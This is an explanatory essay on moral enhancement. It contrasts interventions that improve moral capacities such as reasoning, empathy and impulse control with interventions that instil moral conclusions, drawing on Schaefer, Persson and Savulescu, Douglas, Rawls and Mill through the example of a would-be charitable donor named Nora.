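# Improving people's moral capacities versus giving them moral conclusions

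## What separates a moral capacity from a moral conclusion

Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to make people morally better, whether by teaching, technology or medicine. Some attempts aim to improve a moral capacity, which is an ability, such as reasoning, attention, empathy or impulse control, that people use in moral judgement or conduct and that can serve many different values. Others supply a moral conclusion, meaning a particular value, principle or verdict, such as "eating meat is wrong". Philosophers disagree about whether an enhancer (the state, school, company or AI system that chooses the intervention) should improve capacities or supply conclusions, and some doubt that the two can be separated.

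Take one person, Nora, who has fifty pounds a month to spare and is deciding whether to give it to charity. She believes that suffering matters just as much far away as nearby, yet only appeals from her own town move her. She also thinks, on reflection, that she ought to give, and most months the money goes on taxis. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on AI systems that give moral advice, use charitable giving to illustrate how people fall short morally: they lack information, their biases mislead them, or their will is weak. Nora has at least two of these troubles. Suppose four interventions are on offer:

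- A logic course teaches her to spot contradictions among her own beliefs.
- Training in taking others' perspective gives her practice at working out what other people see, want and feel.
- A drug makes her less impulsive.
- A device implants the belief that giving to charity is a duty.

The implant looks unlike the rest, because it hands Nora the answer. Saying exactly what the difference consists in is harder.

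### The 2008 papers and what they meant by the term

People have long tried to improve one another's morals, but the present debate is much more recent. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the arguments, dates it to two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, both of which considered improving people's morals with drugs or other biomedical means.

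In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas argues against the view that it is always wrong to enhance healthy people biomedically. Critics often complain that enhancement helps the enhanced at other people's expense, as when a cleverer candidate takes someone else's job. Douglas replies that better motives tend to benefit everyone else. He counts a person as morally enhancing herself when she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to leave her future motives, taken together, morally better than they would otherwise have been. She could do this with a pill or through self-discipline. To avoid ruling on which motives are good, he concentrates on "counter-moral emotions", such as aversion to a racial group or an impulse to violence, which on any plausible moral theory are bad motives or interfere with good ones. He allows exceptions, since impulsive aggression may be what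 is needed when one person attacks another in the street.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who wrote the other paper, were motivated by a fear of catastrophe. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) restates their argument that human moral psychology evolved in small societies with simple tools, that more and more people are now gaining the means to destroy life on Earth, and that education alone will probably not make people fit to have such power. Their definition of moral enhancement is narrower than Douglas's. Under the definition in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017), an intervention must strengthen a person's disposition to try, for its own sake, to do what she thinks she morally ought to do. Swimming lessons might help her save a drowning man, but they don't count, and neither does the threat of punishment.

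That definition alone supplies no moral conclusion, and people of almost any moral outlook could use it. But Persson and Savulescu add that we should strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which have some moral content. It is hard to say how much, since they leave moral reasoning to settle whether justice means desert, rights or equality, and which beings altruism should reach. So one of the founding definitions already mixes capacity with conclusion. Perhaps unsurprisingly, *On defining moral enhancement*, a survey of the definitions in use, found no consensus on what the term covers.

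Strengthening a moral capacity does not automatically make someone morally better. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), a handbook chapter that Douglas and Savulescu wrote with Brian Earp, compares moral capacities with hearing: sharper hearing makes someone trapped in a noisy place miserable. Counsellors who feel too much of their clients' grief can wear themselves out and do their jobs worse. The chapter therefore recommends improving the higher-order ability to know when empathy is called for and to summon or suppress it accordingly. Empathy is still a moral capacity when less of it would be better, because people use it in moral judgement and conduct.

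### "Direct" and "indirect", in two senses

The definitions that bear most closely on Nora come from the philosopher G. Owen Schaefer. Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, calls an intervention direct when its designer means it to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with those that the enhancer believes correct. An indirect enhancement is one designed to make people arrive more reliably at correct beliefs, motives and actions, without specifying what these are. (He favours the indirect kind, chiefly because he thinks that direct enhancement on a large scale would suppress moral disagreement.)

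Both definitions depend on what an intervention is designed to do. Schaefer says in a note that the distinction rests partly on the enhancer's intentions. He doesn't require the direct enhancer to be right, so someone who sincerely instils a vicious principle is still doing direct enhancement. The tool doesn't affect the classification. Schaefer counts a drug that improves reasoning as indirect, although it acts on the brain, because it helps people think through moral questions without steering them to an answer. He objects to moral lessons that hammer in principles without reflection, although they require only a teacher.

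Other writers use "direct" and "indirect" differently. According to the philosopher Simon Gaus, Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer call an intervention direct if it targets the brain, as a drug or surgery does, and indirect if it targets the mind, as education or talking therapy does. His summary appears in a comment printed with their reply to him, *Moral Enhancement* (Focquaert and Schermer 2015). On their usage, the reasoning drug is direct and the dogmatic lesson is indirect, the reverse of Schaefer's labels.

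The table combines the two distinctions. Its columns follow Schaefer's distinction in design, with his indirect kind on the left, and its rows follow Focquaert and Schermer's distinction in means.

| | Designed to improve an ability, whatever the person then concludes | Designed to produce a particular belief, motive or act |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the brain** | A drug that improves reasoning; Nora's drug against impulsiveness | The device that implants a duty to give |
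| **Acts through the mind** | The logic course; training in taking others' perspective | Lessons that drill in "you must give to charity" |

Focquaert and Schermer put little weight on their own pair of terms. In a companion reply to the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw, in *Moral Enhancement*, Schermer and Focquaert (2015) say that what matters morally is whether the person takes an active part in the change or passively undergoes it. Shaw had pointed out that hypnosis and subliminal messages work through the mind and still bypass a person's reasoning. They agreed, and placed subliminal messages at the wholly passive end of their scale. Whether the person takes an active part is a third question, and it too is independent of Schaefer's. Nora might work hard at memorising a creed, or sleep through a treatment that leaves her a better reasoner.

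### Three tests on four cases

One way to separate capacities from conclusions is to look at what the intervention changes. The logic course changes reasoning, the perspective training changes Nora's grasp of other minds, and the drug changes impulse control, so all three count as work on capacities. The implant changes a moral belief, so it counts as giving a conclusion. An advantage of this test is that we can apply it without knowing what the enhancer was thinking.

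The distinction is harder to apply to feelings and motives. Persson and Savulescu distinguish empathy, the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be another person, from altruism, which adds a concern that the other person should fare well. A con artist may have plenty of empathy. If Nora's training only sharpens her imagination, it has improved a capacity, but if she also comes to care more about strangers, she has acquired something closer to a value. I expect most real courses do a bit of both. Altruism doesn't fit neatly into either category. Schaefer points out that anyone who sets out to increase it has to decide what people's well-being consists in and how much altruism morality demands, both contested moral questions.

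Schaefer's own definitions give a second test, the enhancer's aim. Under this test, the logic course could be classified either way, even with the same syllabus. It is indirect enhancement if it is taught so that students reason better. But Schaefer also imagines an enhancer who wants people to be more altruistic and picks the methods of reasoning most likely to make them so, and he treats this as direct enhancement that happens to operate on reasoning. The drug's classification also depends on the aim. Schaefer classes treatments for addiction and poor impulse control as indirect to the extent that they help people act on their all-things-considered judgement, but a charity that handed out the same pill to raise donations would be practising direct enhancement.

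Perspective training is a difficult case. Schaefer doubts that emotional enhancement can be indirect at all, because it is unclear how anyone could identify good emotional functioning without judging the morality of its results. The imaginative part of empathy partly avoids this problem, because a trainer can check whether Nora correctly guesses what other people feel. This check is a process measure, meaning a test of how well someone reasons, attends or understands others that ignores the moral conclusions they reach. The trainer has no such test for how much she ought to care.

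Whether the implant counts as direct may depend on who the enhancer is. If someone else imposes it on Nora, it is as direct as an intervention can be. But suppose she already judges that she ought to give, and asks for the same device because her judgement never seems to move her to act. Schaefer groups a policy of letting people adjust their own inclinations in this way with the reduction of weakness of will (akrasia), which means acting against one's own better judgement. He classes this policy as indirect, though he admits that the classification may be controversial.

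Under a third test, which ignores intentions, an intervention gives Nora a conclusion if someone who knew her well could predict where she would end up. The implant fails this test because she will certainly believe in the duty. She may still not give, though, because the implant does nothing about her spending on taxis. The drug is more likely to lead her to give. She already thinks she ought to and only her impulses stand in the way, so anyone who knows this can predict the drug's effect. Judged by what it alters, the drug seemed more open-ended than the implant, but it does more to determine whether she gives.

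If a man is convinced that charities do harm and donates only when a collector catches him off guard, the same drug will predictably stop his donations. The drug's effect depends on starting values, the moral beliefs and feelings a person already has when the capacity improves. The drug therefore has no single moral direction, although its effect on any one person may be quite easy to foresee. In a population where most people already think they should give, the drug would presumably raise total giving, and a forecaster could have predicted the rise.

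The effect of the logic course is harder to predict. Nora will notice that her belief about distance clashes with her habit of responding only to local appeals. She can resolve the clash by giving abroad, or by deciding that nearness matters after all. Her teacher probably could not predict which, though an old friend might. The effect of perspective training depends heavily on whose perspective she practises taking. *Moral Neuroenhancement* describes the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to react more strongly to the suffering of one known individual than to the greater suffering of people they cannot picture. A course built around one child's story could push Nora towards appeals that feature a single child and away from a charity that would do more good. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review, similarly reports that using stimulation to enhance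 the psychological processes behind moral behaviour can improve conduct in some situations and worsen it in others. The review calls the evidence limited, but it is enough to show that a stronger capacity and a better result need separate forecasts.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether neutrality of aim (not acting in order to favour one moral outlook) is enough without neutrality of effect (not in fact favouring one). Schaefer concedes that better reasoning may in practice favour some moral ideas, because some are more coherent or less biased than others. He accepts this because the enhancer never presupposed which ideas would win. Someone who judges by predictable results will answer that an enhancer who can foresee which ideas will win has effectively chosen them.

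How much this matters depends on how well the enhancer can predict people. A logic teacher can foresee very little, but a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, including predicting people, might foresee each student's conclusions before the first lesson. Persson and Savulescu's *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) describes a related idea, the "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the atrocious ones. If the enhancer could predict students that well, the logic course might fail the third test as plainly as the implant does.

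Scale matters too. Implanting a belief in Nora alone does no harm to pluralism, the lasting presence of several reasonable moral outlooks in one society. If everyone were given the belief, one of those outlooks would disappear. If the treatment also made people less ready to question the belief, it could lead to value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. A widely used logic course whose students all predictably reached the same view would also reduce the variety of outlooks, but it would leave them better able to notice if the view was mistaken.

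## The case for improving capacities and leaving conclusions to each person

Schaefer bases his case for improving only people's capacities on John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech in *On Liberty* (1859), which argued against censorship and religious persecution. Schaefer thinks that much the same reasoning counts against any programme that would bring a large part of a society round to the enhancer's moral views, and that one can accept it without sharing Mill's utilitarianism. Such a programme would not have to force anyone. It could use moral instruction in public schools, a propaganda campaign, or subsidies for the treatments that officials favour and bans on the ones they dislike.

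He leaves aside isolated cases, such as one person who takes a pill to become kinder. He also exempts ordinary argument, which aims to change minds, because the listener weighs the reasons and can reject them. He mostly exempts punishment, since a thief who stops stealing only because he fears prison keeps his own opinion about theft.

### The argument from Mill

Schaefer begins with the possibility that the enhancer is wrong. Anyone who proposes to enhance a whole population already believes that people often go wrong about morality, and has no good reason to think himself an exception. This alone proves little, since a government can also set the wrong tax rate, but people remain free to complain about a bad tax rate. Mill distinguished between trusting an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming its truth "for the purpose of not permitting its refutation".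 Schaefer thinks that large-scale direct enhancement does the second, whatever the enhancer intends. If more people become attached to one moral idea, fewer hold contrary ideas, and those who do are the most likely to notice a mistake. Dissent, unlike disease, is useful even when most dissenters are wrong, so a programme that reduces it takes away something of use.

The argument holds even if public morals have declined over time, because a return to the older standards would have to start with dissenters.

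Schaefer's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement* (2014), includes an example of how the means of correcting mistakes could disappear. In it, an enhancer sincerely believes that society should promote moral enhancement. This is itself a moral belief, so by her own standards she has reason to include it among the beliefs she instils. A population that was lukewarm about the programme beforehand would strongly support it afterwards, but that support could not be treated as evidence that the programme was good.

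Defenders of direct enhancement can answer that they would change only traits that nearly everyone condemns, such as racism or wanton aggression. Schaefer replies that this agreement does not go far. People who all condemn aggression still disagree about when violence is justified, and an enhancer has to settle on some level of aggression. Mill gives another reason to distrust widespread agreement when he observes in *On Liberty* that people who lack confidence in their own judgement rely on the infallibility of "the world", which for each of them means the part of it they happen to meet. Schaefer's reply is weaker against extreme cases, where, as Earp, Douglas and Savulescu point out in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, everyone can agree that some dispositions are better than others. Schaefer does not insist that his argument defeats every such proposal, and asks people who want to remove the clearest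 wrongs to take the drawbacks seriously and reduce them where they can.

Schaefer would object even if the enhancer happened to be right, because he thinks there is value in reaching a moral view by one's own reasoning. Reasoning tends to produce better views, but he thinks it is also good in itself for the reasoner. He appeals to Socrates, who thought the unexamined life not worth living, though Schaefer's own claim is milder. If Nora receives the implant described earlier, she will believe that giving to charity is a duty, but if a friend asks her why, she can offer only reasons she finds afterwards. There is also a social drawback. People seldom debate what nobody doubts, so a morally unified society would probably talk about morality much less. Debates in which one side pretends to disagree wouldn't help, because real reasoning involves sincerely considering that one may be wrong.

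Earp, Douglas and Savulescu question this objection in *Moral Neuroenhancement*. They note that parents and teachers already instil values in children before explaining them, and ask why enhancement would be significantly worse. Schaefer himself allows parents considerable freedom to teach their children dogmatically, partly because children have limited autonomy. His objection is therefore strongest against programmes aimed at adults, and against any treatment that leaves people unable to reconsider the lesson later, which children can normally do.

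The last part of the argument concerns whether a person's views are their own. Mill complained that conformity makes people like steam-engines, and Schaefer takes the problem to be that a steam-engine has no will of its own. He argues that direct enhancement replaces the person's will with the enhancer's. An obvious objection is that nobody's views are self-made, since genes, upbringing and society produce them all. Schaefer answers with two cases. In one, Alex punches Ben because she intensely dislikes him. In the other, she punches him because Carlos has used a mind-control device on her. Both punches have outside causes, but most people would hold Alex responsible only for the first. He concludes that the origin of a belief or action matters, and suggests that reasoning is the best origin, followed by nature and then another person's will.

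The case of Alex supports only part of the ranking. Carlos compels her, and that compulsion may explain the intuition just as well as the presence of another will. A treatment that slightly raised Alex's concern for others but left her able to think the matter over would seem much less disturbing. Schaefer accepts that some direct interventions do more damage than others. He worries most about biological ones, because a person can choose whether to listen to an argument but cannot choose how a drug alters her brain chemistry. At most, she can discount her new feelings afterwards, if she knows about the drug.

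### Catastrophe as a reason for uniformity

Persson and Savulescu fear that humanity will destroy itself unless its morals improve. If they are right, a morally stagnant society seems better than no society at all. Schaefer's reply draws on Mill's response to a similar claim. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a philosopher and by most accounts a wise man, suppressed Christianity because he thought social cohesion required doctrinal unity. Many rulers have defended suppression in the same way. Schaefer concludes that we are as fallible as Marcus Aurelius was, and that most mistakes are tolerable because people can correct them later, but suppression prevents them from doing so. A society that made itself morally uniform to avoid one catastrophe might be unable to make the moral changes needed to avoid the next.

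The example of Marcus Aurelius shows that a ruler's confidence that an emergency exists is poor evidence that it does. But an alleged emergency may still be real, and a society that doesn't survive a catastrophe can't correct anything afterward. Schaefer seems to recognize this, since he concedes in his conclusion that his objections may not be decisive, especially if direct enhancement is necessary for humanity's survival. Whoever invokes the catastrophe then has to show both that the danger is real and that nothing milder would avert it.

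### Rawls's competent judge

If enhancers are to improve capacities instead, they need to know which ones. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) offer a list in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*. Savulescu also wants, with Persson, to strengthen altruism, and he and Schaefer say that the two proposals are compatible. Schaefer and Savulescu have in mind people whose moral judgement affects others, such as judges, jurors, officials and members of ethics committees. They define moral reliability as how likely someone is to reach the right moral conclusion. The simplest way to measure this would be to count right answers, but the examiner would need to know the answers, and one could ask why anybody should trust the examiner.

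John Rawls faced a similar difficulty in 1951, in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". His method identifies competent judges, collects the judgements they make under suitable conditions, looks for principles that would account for those judgements, and checks that the principles are reasonable. Rawls could not say that a competent judge is someone who accepts the right principles, because the judges were supposed to help him find them. He therefore refused to define a judge "in terms of what he says or by what principles he uses", and instead listed characteristics: intelligence, knowledge of the world, willingness to revise one's views, and what he called sympathetic knowledge of other people's interests.

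Schaefer and Savulescu adopt Rawls's judge but not the rest of his method. They claim only that their capacities tend to make people's judgments more reliable, so someone with all of them may still judge badly and someone with none may judge well. In *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Alican (2017) argues that the outcome of Rawls's work has from the beginning been "more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed", and he looks for the origin of this discrepancy in the 1951 paper. His criticism applies less to Schaefer and Savulescu, who do not go on to derive moral principles, but a list of characteristics can also contain assumptions.

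### The six capacities

Schaefer and Savulescu replace Rawls's intelligence with *logical competence*, because they see no clear link between, say, skill with numbers and moral reasoning in most contexts. They imagine someone who believes that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, however mild the corruption; that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt; and that this politician should go unpunished because she does so much good. The first two beliefs together contradict the third. The correct moral views, whatever they are, should be consistent with one another, so this person has made at least one mistake. She cannot work out from logic alone which belief to give up, as with Nora's clashing beliefs.

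*Conceptual understanding*, also drawn from Rawls's notion of intelligence, is a clear grasp of what a moral idea contains, how strong it is and what it applies to. Someone who believes that killing is wrong needs to know what counts as killing before she can apply the belief, and she needs some sense of the belief's strength when it conflicts with another. A vague idea leads to unreliable inferences even if the logic is sound. Testing whether people have the right concept of justice would require taking sides about justice, so Schaefer and Savulescu would look at more general abilities, such as attention to detail and comprehension of abstract content.

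Schaefer and Savulescu illustrate *empirical competence* with the example of a Senator Barney. Everyone may agree that people who accept bribes deserve punishment, but whether the senator deserves it depends on whether he took one. To decide, a juror has to judge how reliable the witness is, know what counts as a bribe, and remember the evidence correctly. Schaefer and Savulescu concede that knowledge of facts is not strictly a procedure. They include it because they prefer procedures in order to avoid begging moral questions, and relying on facts about Barney's bank account doesn't presuppose an answer to any moral question.

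*Openness to revision* is a motive, and without it the other capacities could do little. A woman who sees the contradiction in her views about corrupt politicians might decide to live with it, perhaps out of pride. She has failed to change her mind, which is different from failing, through weakness of will, to do what she has already decided is right. Schaefer and Savulescu accept some conservatism, since someone who constantly changes her views becomes hard to rely on. But refusing ever to reconsider would make sense only for a person whose moral thinking was already as good as a human's could be.

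Schaefer and Savulescu replace Rawls's appeal to sympathy with *empathetic understanding*. Like altruism, sympathy involves more than empathy, because it combines awareness of someone's suffering with a desire to relieve it. They exclude it because an enhancer who promoted sympathy would be assuming that people ought to relieve suffering, which is a moral principle, even if many moral theories accept it. Empathy supplies information that people with very different principles can use. Someone who would weigh torture against the prevention of terrorism needs to know how bad torture is, and so does someone who wants to justify an absolute ban. Undergoing torture would be the surest way to find out, but Rawls suggested "imaginative appraisal" as a more reasonable standard.

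They also drop Rawls's demand that a judge react to other people's states of mind as he would to his own, because accurate empathy requires imagining what a situation is like for the people in it. A man who thinks homosexuality is immoral might imagine himself gay, decide that he would deserve the discrimination, and so miss how much it harms gay people who do not share his view.

Rawls's paper warns against bias in several places, mostly against self-interest, and Schaefer and Savulescu make *avoidance of bias* a separate capacity. They define a bias as taking into account something that isn't relevant to the judgement. If irrelevant factors have less influence, relevant ones count for more, and the judgement should improve. Since an enhancer who decides what is relevant may already be taking a moral side, they offer a narrower fallback definition, which counts only factors that the person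 herself considers irrelevant. A juror who rejects racism but gives Black defendants longer sentences is biased on both definitions, while a convinced white supremacist who does the same is biased only on the first. Schaefer and Savulescu think such people are rare enough that the narrower definition would still cover most bias.

All six capacities operate on people's existing moral convictions, so the proposal depends on those convictions being fairly good. Critics call the problem of starting from bad convictions "garbage in, garbage out", and their usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over a runaway slave. In his thesis, Schaefer answers the general worry with a premise he calls moral optimism, that people's basic moral intuitions are more likely to be right than wrong. He argues that anyone who holds moral views with confidence must assume that she tends to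 keep the right intuition when two of hers conflict. She has no evidence of having a moral faculty that others lack, so she should trust them in the same way.

The first step identifies an assumption that a confident person has to make, but doesn't show that it is true. There is also a tension with the argument from Mill, because Schaefer needs people to be unreliable enough that nobody should trust an enhancer's conclusions, but reliable enough that thinking harder will generally improve their own. Both can be true if moral error is common but correctable. In that case, an enhancer's intuitions are no better than anyone else's, and everyone does better when people can keep arguing.

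### Why emotions are harder

One objection is that morality depends on feeling at least as much as on reasoning, so a programme that improves only reasoning leaves out half the subject. Schaefer argues that even sentimentalists, who ground moral judgements in emotion, could not design an indirect programme that improves emotions. David Hume held that moral feelings are universal in the human species. If so, everybody already has the right ones and there is nothing to enhance. Many modern sentimentalists say instead that to judge something wrong is to think a certain feeling towards it appropriate. On this theory, an enhancer who wanted to improve people's feelings would have to make a moral judgement about which feelings are appropriate, and so would be doing direct enhancement.

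Sentimentalists can still support training in reasoning. Hume thought that people often need to do a good deal of reasoning, to establish the facts and draw the right distinctions, before they have the proper moral feeling.

Schaefer's worry also applies to the higher-order control of empathy that Earp, Douglas and Savulescu recommend in *Moral Neuroenhancement*. To tell whether Nora has acquired this control, a trainer needs some view about when empathy is desirable, and trainers with different moral outlooks will judge her differently.

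### Weakness of will and self-enhancement

People who reason well may still not do what they decide. Schaefer and Savulescu do not include overcoming weakness of will among their six capacities because the list concerns judgement, but they accept that it would be a good supplement. Schaefer treats reducing weakness of will as a second form of indirect enhancement, alongside improving reasoning. His example, much like Nora's case, is a person who recognises a moral duty to donate large sums because the money could save lives, but remains tight-fisted.

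To show that reducing weakness of will makes people morally better, and not merely more effective, Schaefer has to argue that a considered judgement (what a person, on reflection, thinks is right) is usually better than the impulse that overrides it. He argues that people weigh many considerations when they reflect, but very few when they act on a craving or a flash of temper. A considered judgement has also survived some comparison with competing arguments. Huckleberry Finn is an exception, since his weakness leads him to do the right thing, but Schaefer says that a reliable improvement need only help more often than it harms. He thinks that reducing weakness of will would also give people more control over their own lives.

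An enhancer could strengthen the will in general, or people could change the particular desires that get in their way. Nora's request for the implant was of the second kind, which Schaefer allows if each person chooses it for herself. The state would permit such treatments and perhaps fund research into them, but nobody would press anyone to undergo one. Treatment would not change a patient's considered judgements, so a dissenter would still dissent and would only act on her views more often. Schaefer admits that few people may care enough to volunteer, though he would not object if millions did.

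Voluntariness stops people from imposing their wills on one another, but it doesn't improve their judgement. Under Schaefer's policy, a man who has sincerely concluded that he should cut off his gay son, but keeps relenting out of affection, could use the same treatment to stop relenting. Schaefer would presumably reply that such fathers are outnumbered by well-meaning people who never get round to giving. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and he supports it only with general reasoning.

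### Drugs that help people learn

Philosophers disagree about whether a drug can improve moral understanding or only change how people feel. Robert Sparrow has argued that someone who reads Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgemental, while someone who takes a pill merely undergoes a change of sentiment. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu reply by asking about a person who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that makes the book's moral lessons more apparent or more compelling. They want a drug to facilitate moral learning, not determine it, so the reader would still have to engage with the book and decide what to make of it.

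Earp, Douglas and Savulescu consider only voluntary drug use, with valid consent and after thorough research into risks and benefits. They see the most promise in a drug that supplements established methods of moral education and leaves the user able to reflect critically on any insight she seems to gain. They don't claim that any existing drug meets these conditions, though they think modafinil and methylphenidate, which people already take in the hope of thinking better, might one day. They find precedents in the ritual use of hallucinogens, such as Amazonian ayahuasca ceremonies, in which the drink supposedly helps initiates appreciate the shaman's teaching. They do not recommend taking any of these drugs.

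The precedents also show that someone else may choose what the drug helps a person learn. Many traditional societies have given hallucinogens to young people in coming-of-age rituals to turn them into morally competent adults. The drug may only facilitate learning, but the elders have chosen the lesson. The same problem can arise with Tolstoy. If the pill makes his lessons clearer, the reader can judge them better. But if it makes them more compelling whether or not they are sound, she has become easier to persuade, and whoever chose the book has largely chosen her conclusion. The second condition, that she can still reflect critically, separates the two cases. A cautious researcher would have to check that it holds by giving some participants a book with unsound lessons.

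Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, thinks that both Schaefer's indirect enhancement and the facilitating role could withstand many of the usual objections, including those about freedom and the loss of healthy disagreement. She still judges the neurotechnological version "overly speculative on empirical grounds" and wonders whether such sophisticated interventions are feasible. That criticism does not apply to logic courses, which need no new technology.

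### What the enhancer may not check

Schaefer says that an enhancer who only improves people's capacities cannot judge the programme by the moral quality of what they go on to think and do, though that would be the most natural test. If the enhancer did, she would be measuring success by her own moral views and keeping the methods that produced agreement with them, which would turn the programme into direct moral enhancement. She may use only process measures. For example, a logic teacher can test whether his students spot contradictions more often, but he must not count how many of them give to charity.

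These measures can show the teacher that the students reason better, which is half of what he wants to know. Whether better reasoning also makes them morally better rests on a theoretical argument that no result available to him could confirm or refute.

On the view Schaefer defends in his thesis, the enhancer can't count it as a failure if people who have been through the programme become prone to theft, or as a success if they become unusually kind and generous. He thinks we should be prepared to accept this because the enhancer's own ideas may be so warped that she misjudges the people she has improved. The next generation can decide for itself whether the methods were reliable and change them if it thinks fit. Someone might fear a downward spiral, in which people with slightly worse judgement choose slightly worse methods for their children. Schaefer answers that ordinary education has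 run the same risk for generations without any such decline.

Schaefer considers an exception for extreme cases. An enhancer might revise a method because of its results if the people due to undergo it agree beforehand that those results would be morally worse, the method still rests mainly on theoretical grounds, and the results look immensely bad. He tests this on a society that accepts slavery and regards abolitionism as abhorrent. An enhancer there finds that the best training in reasoning turns people into abolitionists, and she adjusts it until it no longer does, which meets all three conditions. Schaefer grants that this is a serious drawback, but he thinks that a method with mostly sound foundations would wear the prejudice away over time, and that the delay might be worth accepting as protection against real catastrophes. In his example, the slaves would be the ones harmed by the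 delay. He ends by doubting that enhancers should use the exception at all. He argues that training in reasoning and self-control is unlikely to change people radically in the near term, so the safeguard would mostly slow down the moral progress the programme is meant to bring about.

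## The case for instilling some moral content directly

Schaefer expects training in reasoning to change people slowly. That is reassuring to those who mainly fear an overbearing enhancer, but anyone who thinks humanity is already in danger may want something stronger. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen two motives, altruism and a sense of justice, because they fear what smarter people could do if their motives stayed the same.

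### The argument from catastrophe

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several strangers on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Killing takes only the means, whereas saving lives requires finding people whose lives are under threat and being able to remove the threat. On the estimate they use, most people in rich countries could save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by donating, which looks like a counterexample. They answer that donors can do so much good only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built efficient aid agencies. They say a fair comparison would be with equally efficient agencies for killing, with no laws to restrain them.

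They also compare a person's life to a house of cards, because it depends on many conditions and removing any one of them ends it. A killer therefore takes away the victim's whole future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that future depends on. They apply the same reasoning to the planet. They call an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever "Ultimate Harm", and point out that nobody could guarantee worthwhile life for ever.

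Persson and Savulescu think that perhaps millions of people will have the means to cause Ultimate Harm this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. In a group that large, even a tiny proportion of malicious people is too many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science that produces such weapons, so in that respect it increases the danger until people's motives improve. Persson and Savulescu don't want to halt cognitive enhancement, because scientists also have to discover how to improve motives.

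The bioethicist John Harris is Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critic. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are old ones, such as education and parental supervision, and general improvements in thinking. Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is right doesn't make people do it. Someone can realise that racism is false and still react with hostility to foreigners, and they suspect that much professed anti-racism hides a xenophobia that can break out under pressure, as it did in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), Carter and Gordon also object that cognitive and moral enhancement are not separable aims, because a person needs certain moral goods to flourish as a thinker. This may be true, but a person can presumably learn to engineer a virus without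 flourishing as a thinker.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument needs more than a general rise in altruism. If most people became kinder, the few who would release a virus might be as malicious as before, and they are the least likely to volunteer for treatment. The danger they pose is a reason to treat everyone, or to find and treat those few, and both are far more drastic than offering a pill. A general rise would do more to reduce harms that build up from many ordinary people's selfish decisions, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Ahlskog (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, separates the two kinds of danger and says that his own proposals address only the second. Persson and Savulescu admit that drugs or genetic treatments that could reduce either danger are not close to being available, and may come too late.

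### Defects that nobody defends

In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) argues, more modestly, that individuals should be allowed to weaken their own counter-moral emotions. He describes a judge called James, who grew up in a racist environment and knows that the feelings he acquired there still make him harsher towards African-American defendants. A drug would reduce the influence of those feelings.

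Harris objects that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so the obvious remedy is education. Douglas replies that the psychological evidence available in 2011 suggested that quick reactions of fear or disgust towards people of another race are uncorrelated with belief in racial stereotypes and involve different brain systems. Even where a false belief has caused the feeling, treatment can bypass the belief. Therapists, for example, reduce a patient's fear of spiders through gradual exposure, without correcting her mistakes about which spiders are poisonous. People also manage their own feelings indirectly, and few would object if a man who keeps cheating on his partners stayed away from the bar where he is tempted.

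James is like the juror who rejects racism but gives Black defendants longer sentences, so even Schaefer and Savulescu could count his drug as improving a capacity. The same drug would also improve a committed racist's motives in Douglas's sense, but by overriding his moral view.

In *Ethical Reflections on Genetic Enhancement with the Aim of Enlarging Altruism* (2015), the philosopher David DeGrazia describes people's concern for others as parochial and their imaginations as weak. He considers genetic means of strengthening both the disposition to altruism and the ability to grasp vividly what strangers need. To deal with moral disagreement, he would generally have the state support only changes that every reasonable moral outlook could accept. Most of his examples correct defects such as sadism, prejudice against outsiders, impulsive violence and weakness of will. Adults choosing for themselves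 could go further, so a progressive might choose more compassion for the needy and a conservative a stronger sense of personal responsibility.

DeGrazia's focus on defects helps, since people with different ideals of character can still agree that a sadist has something wrong with him. But the agreement he relies on is among people with "reasonable" outlooks, meaning outlooks that accord people some kind of moral equality. Socialists and libertarians count as reasonable, and neo-Nazis do not. His common ground is therefore shared by people who already accept one important moral premise. DeGrazia acknowledges that it is hard to define "reasonable" without begging the question.

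In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the philosopher of education Michael Hand asks how teachers can secure children's commitment to moral standards without indoctrinating them, when reasonable adults disagree about morality. He argues that some standards fall outside this disagreement. People who live together with limited sympathy for one another and limited resources will keep falling into conflict unless nearly all of them accept certain standards, such as those against killing, stealing and cheating. He thinks this justification is strong enough for teachers to teach those standards as true, so that pupils accept them and understand the reasons for them. Where the arguments for a standard are inconclusive, he thinks teachers should present the arguments and let pupils decide.

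Hand's test is the strength of the justification. This is a better test than agreement because an opinion that everyone shares may still have little to support it. Someone has to judge the justification, and that person may be wrong, as in the argument from Mill. But Hand's pupils learn the reasons along with the standard, so they can challenge it later if the reasons turn out to be bad. Because a drug that strengthens altruism supplies no reasons, the parallel with schools supports teaching some moral content more strongly than it supports producing it chemically.

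### What "justice" and "altruism" leave open

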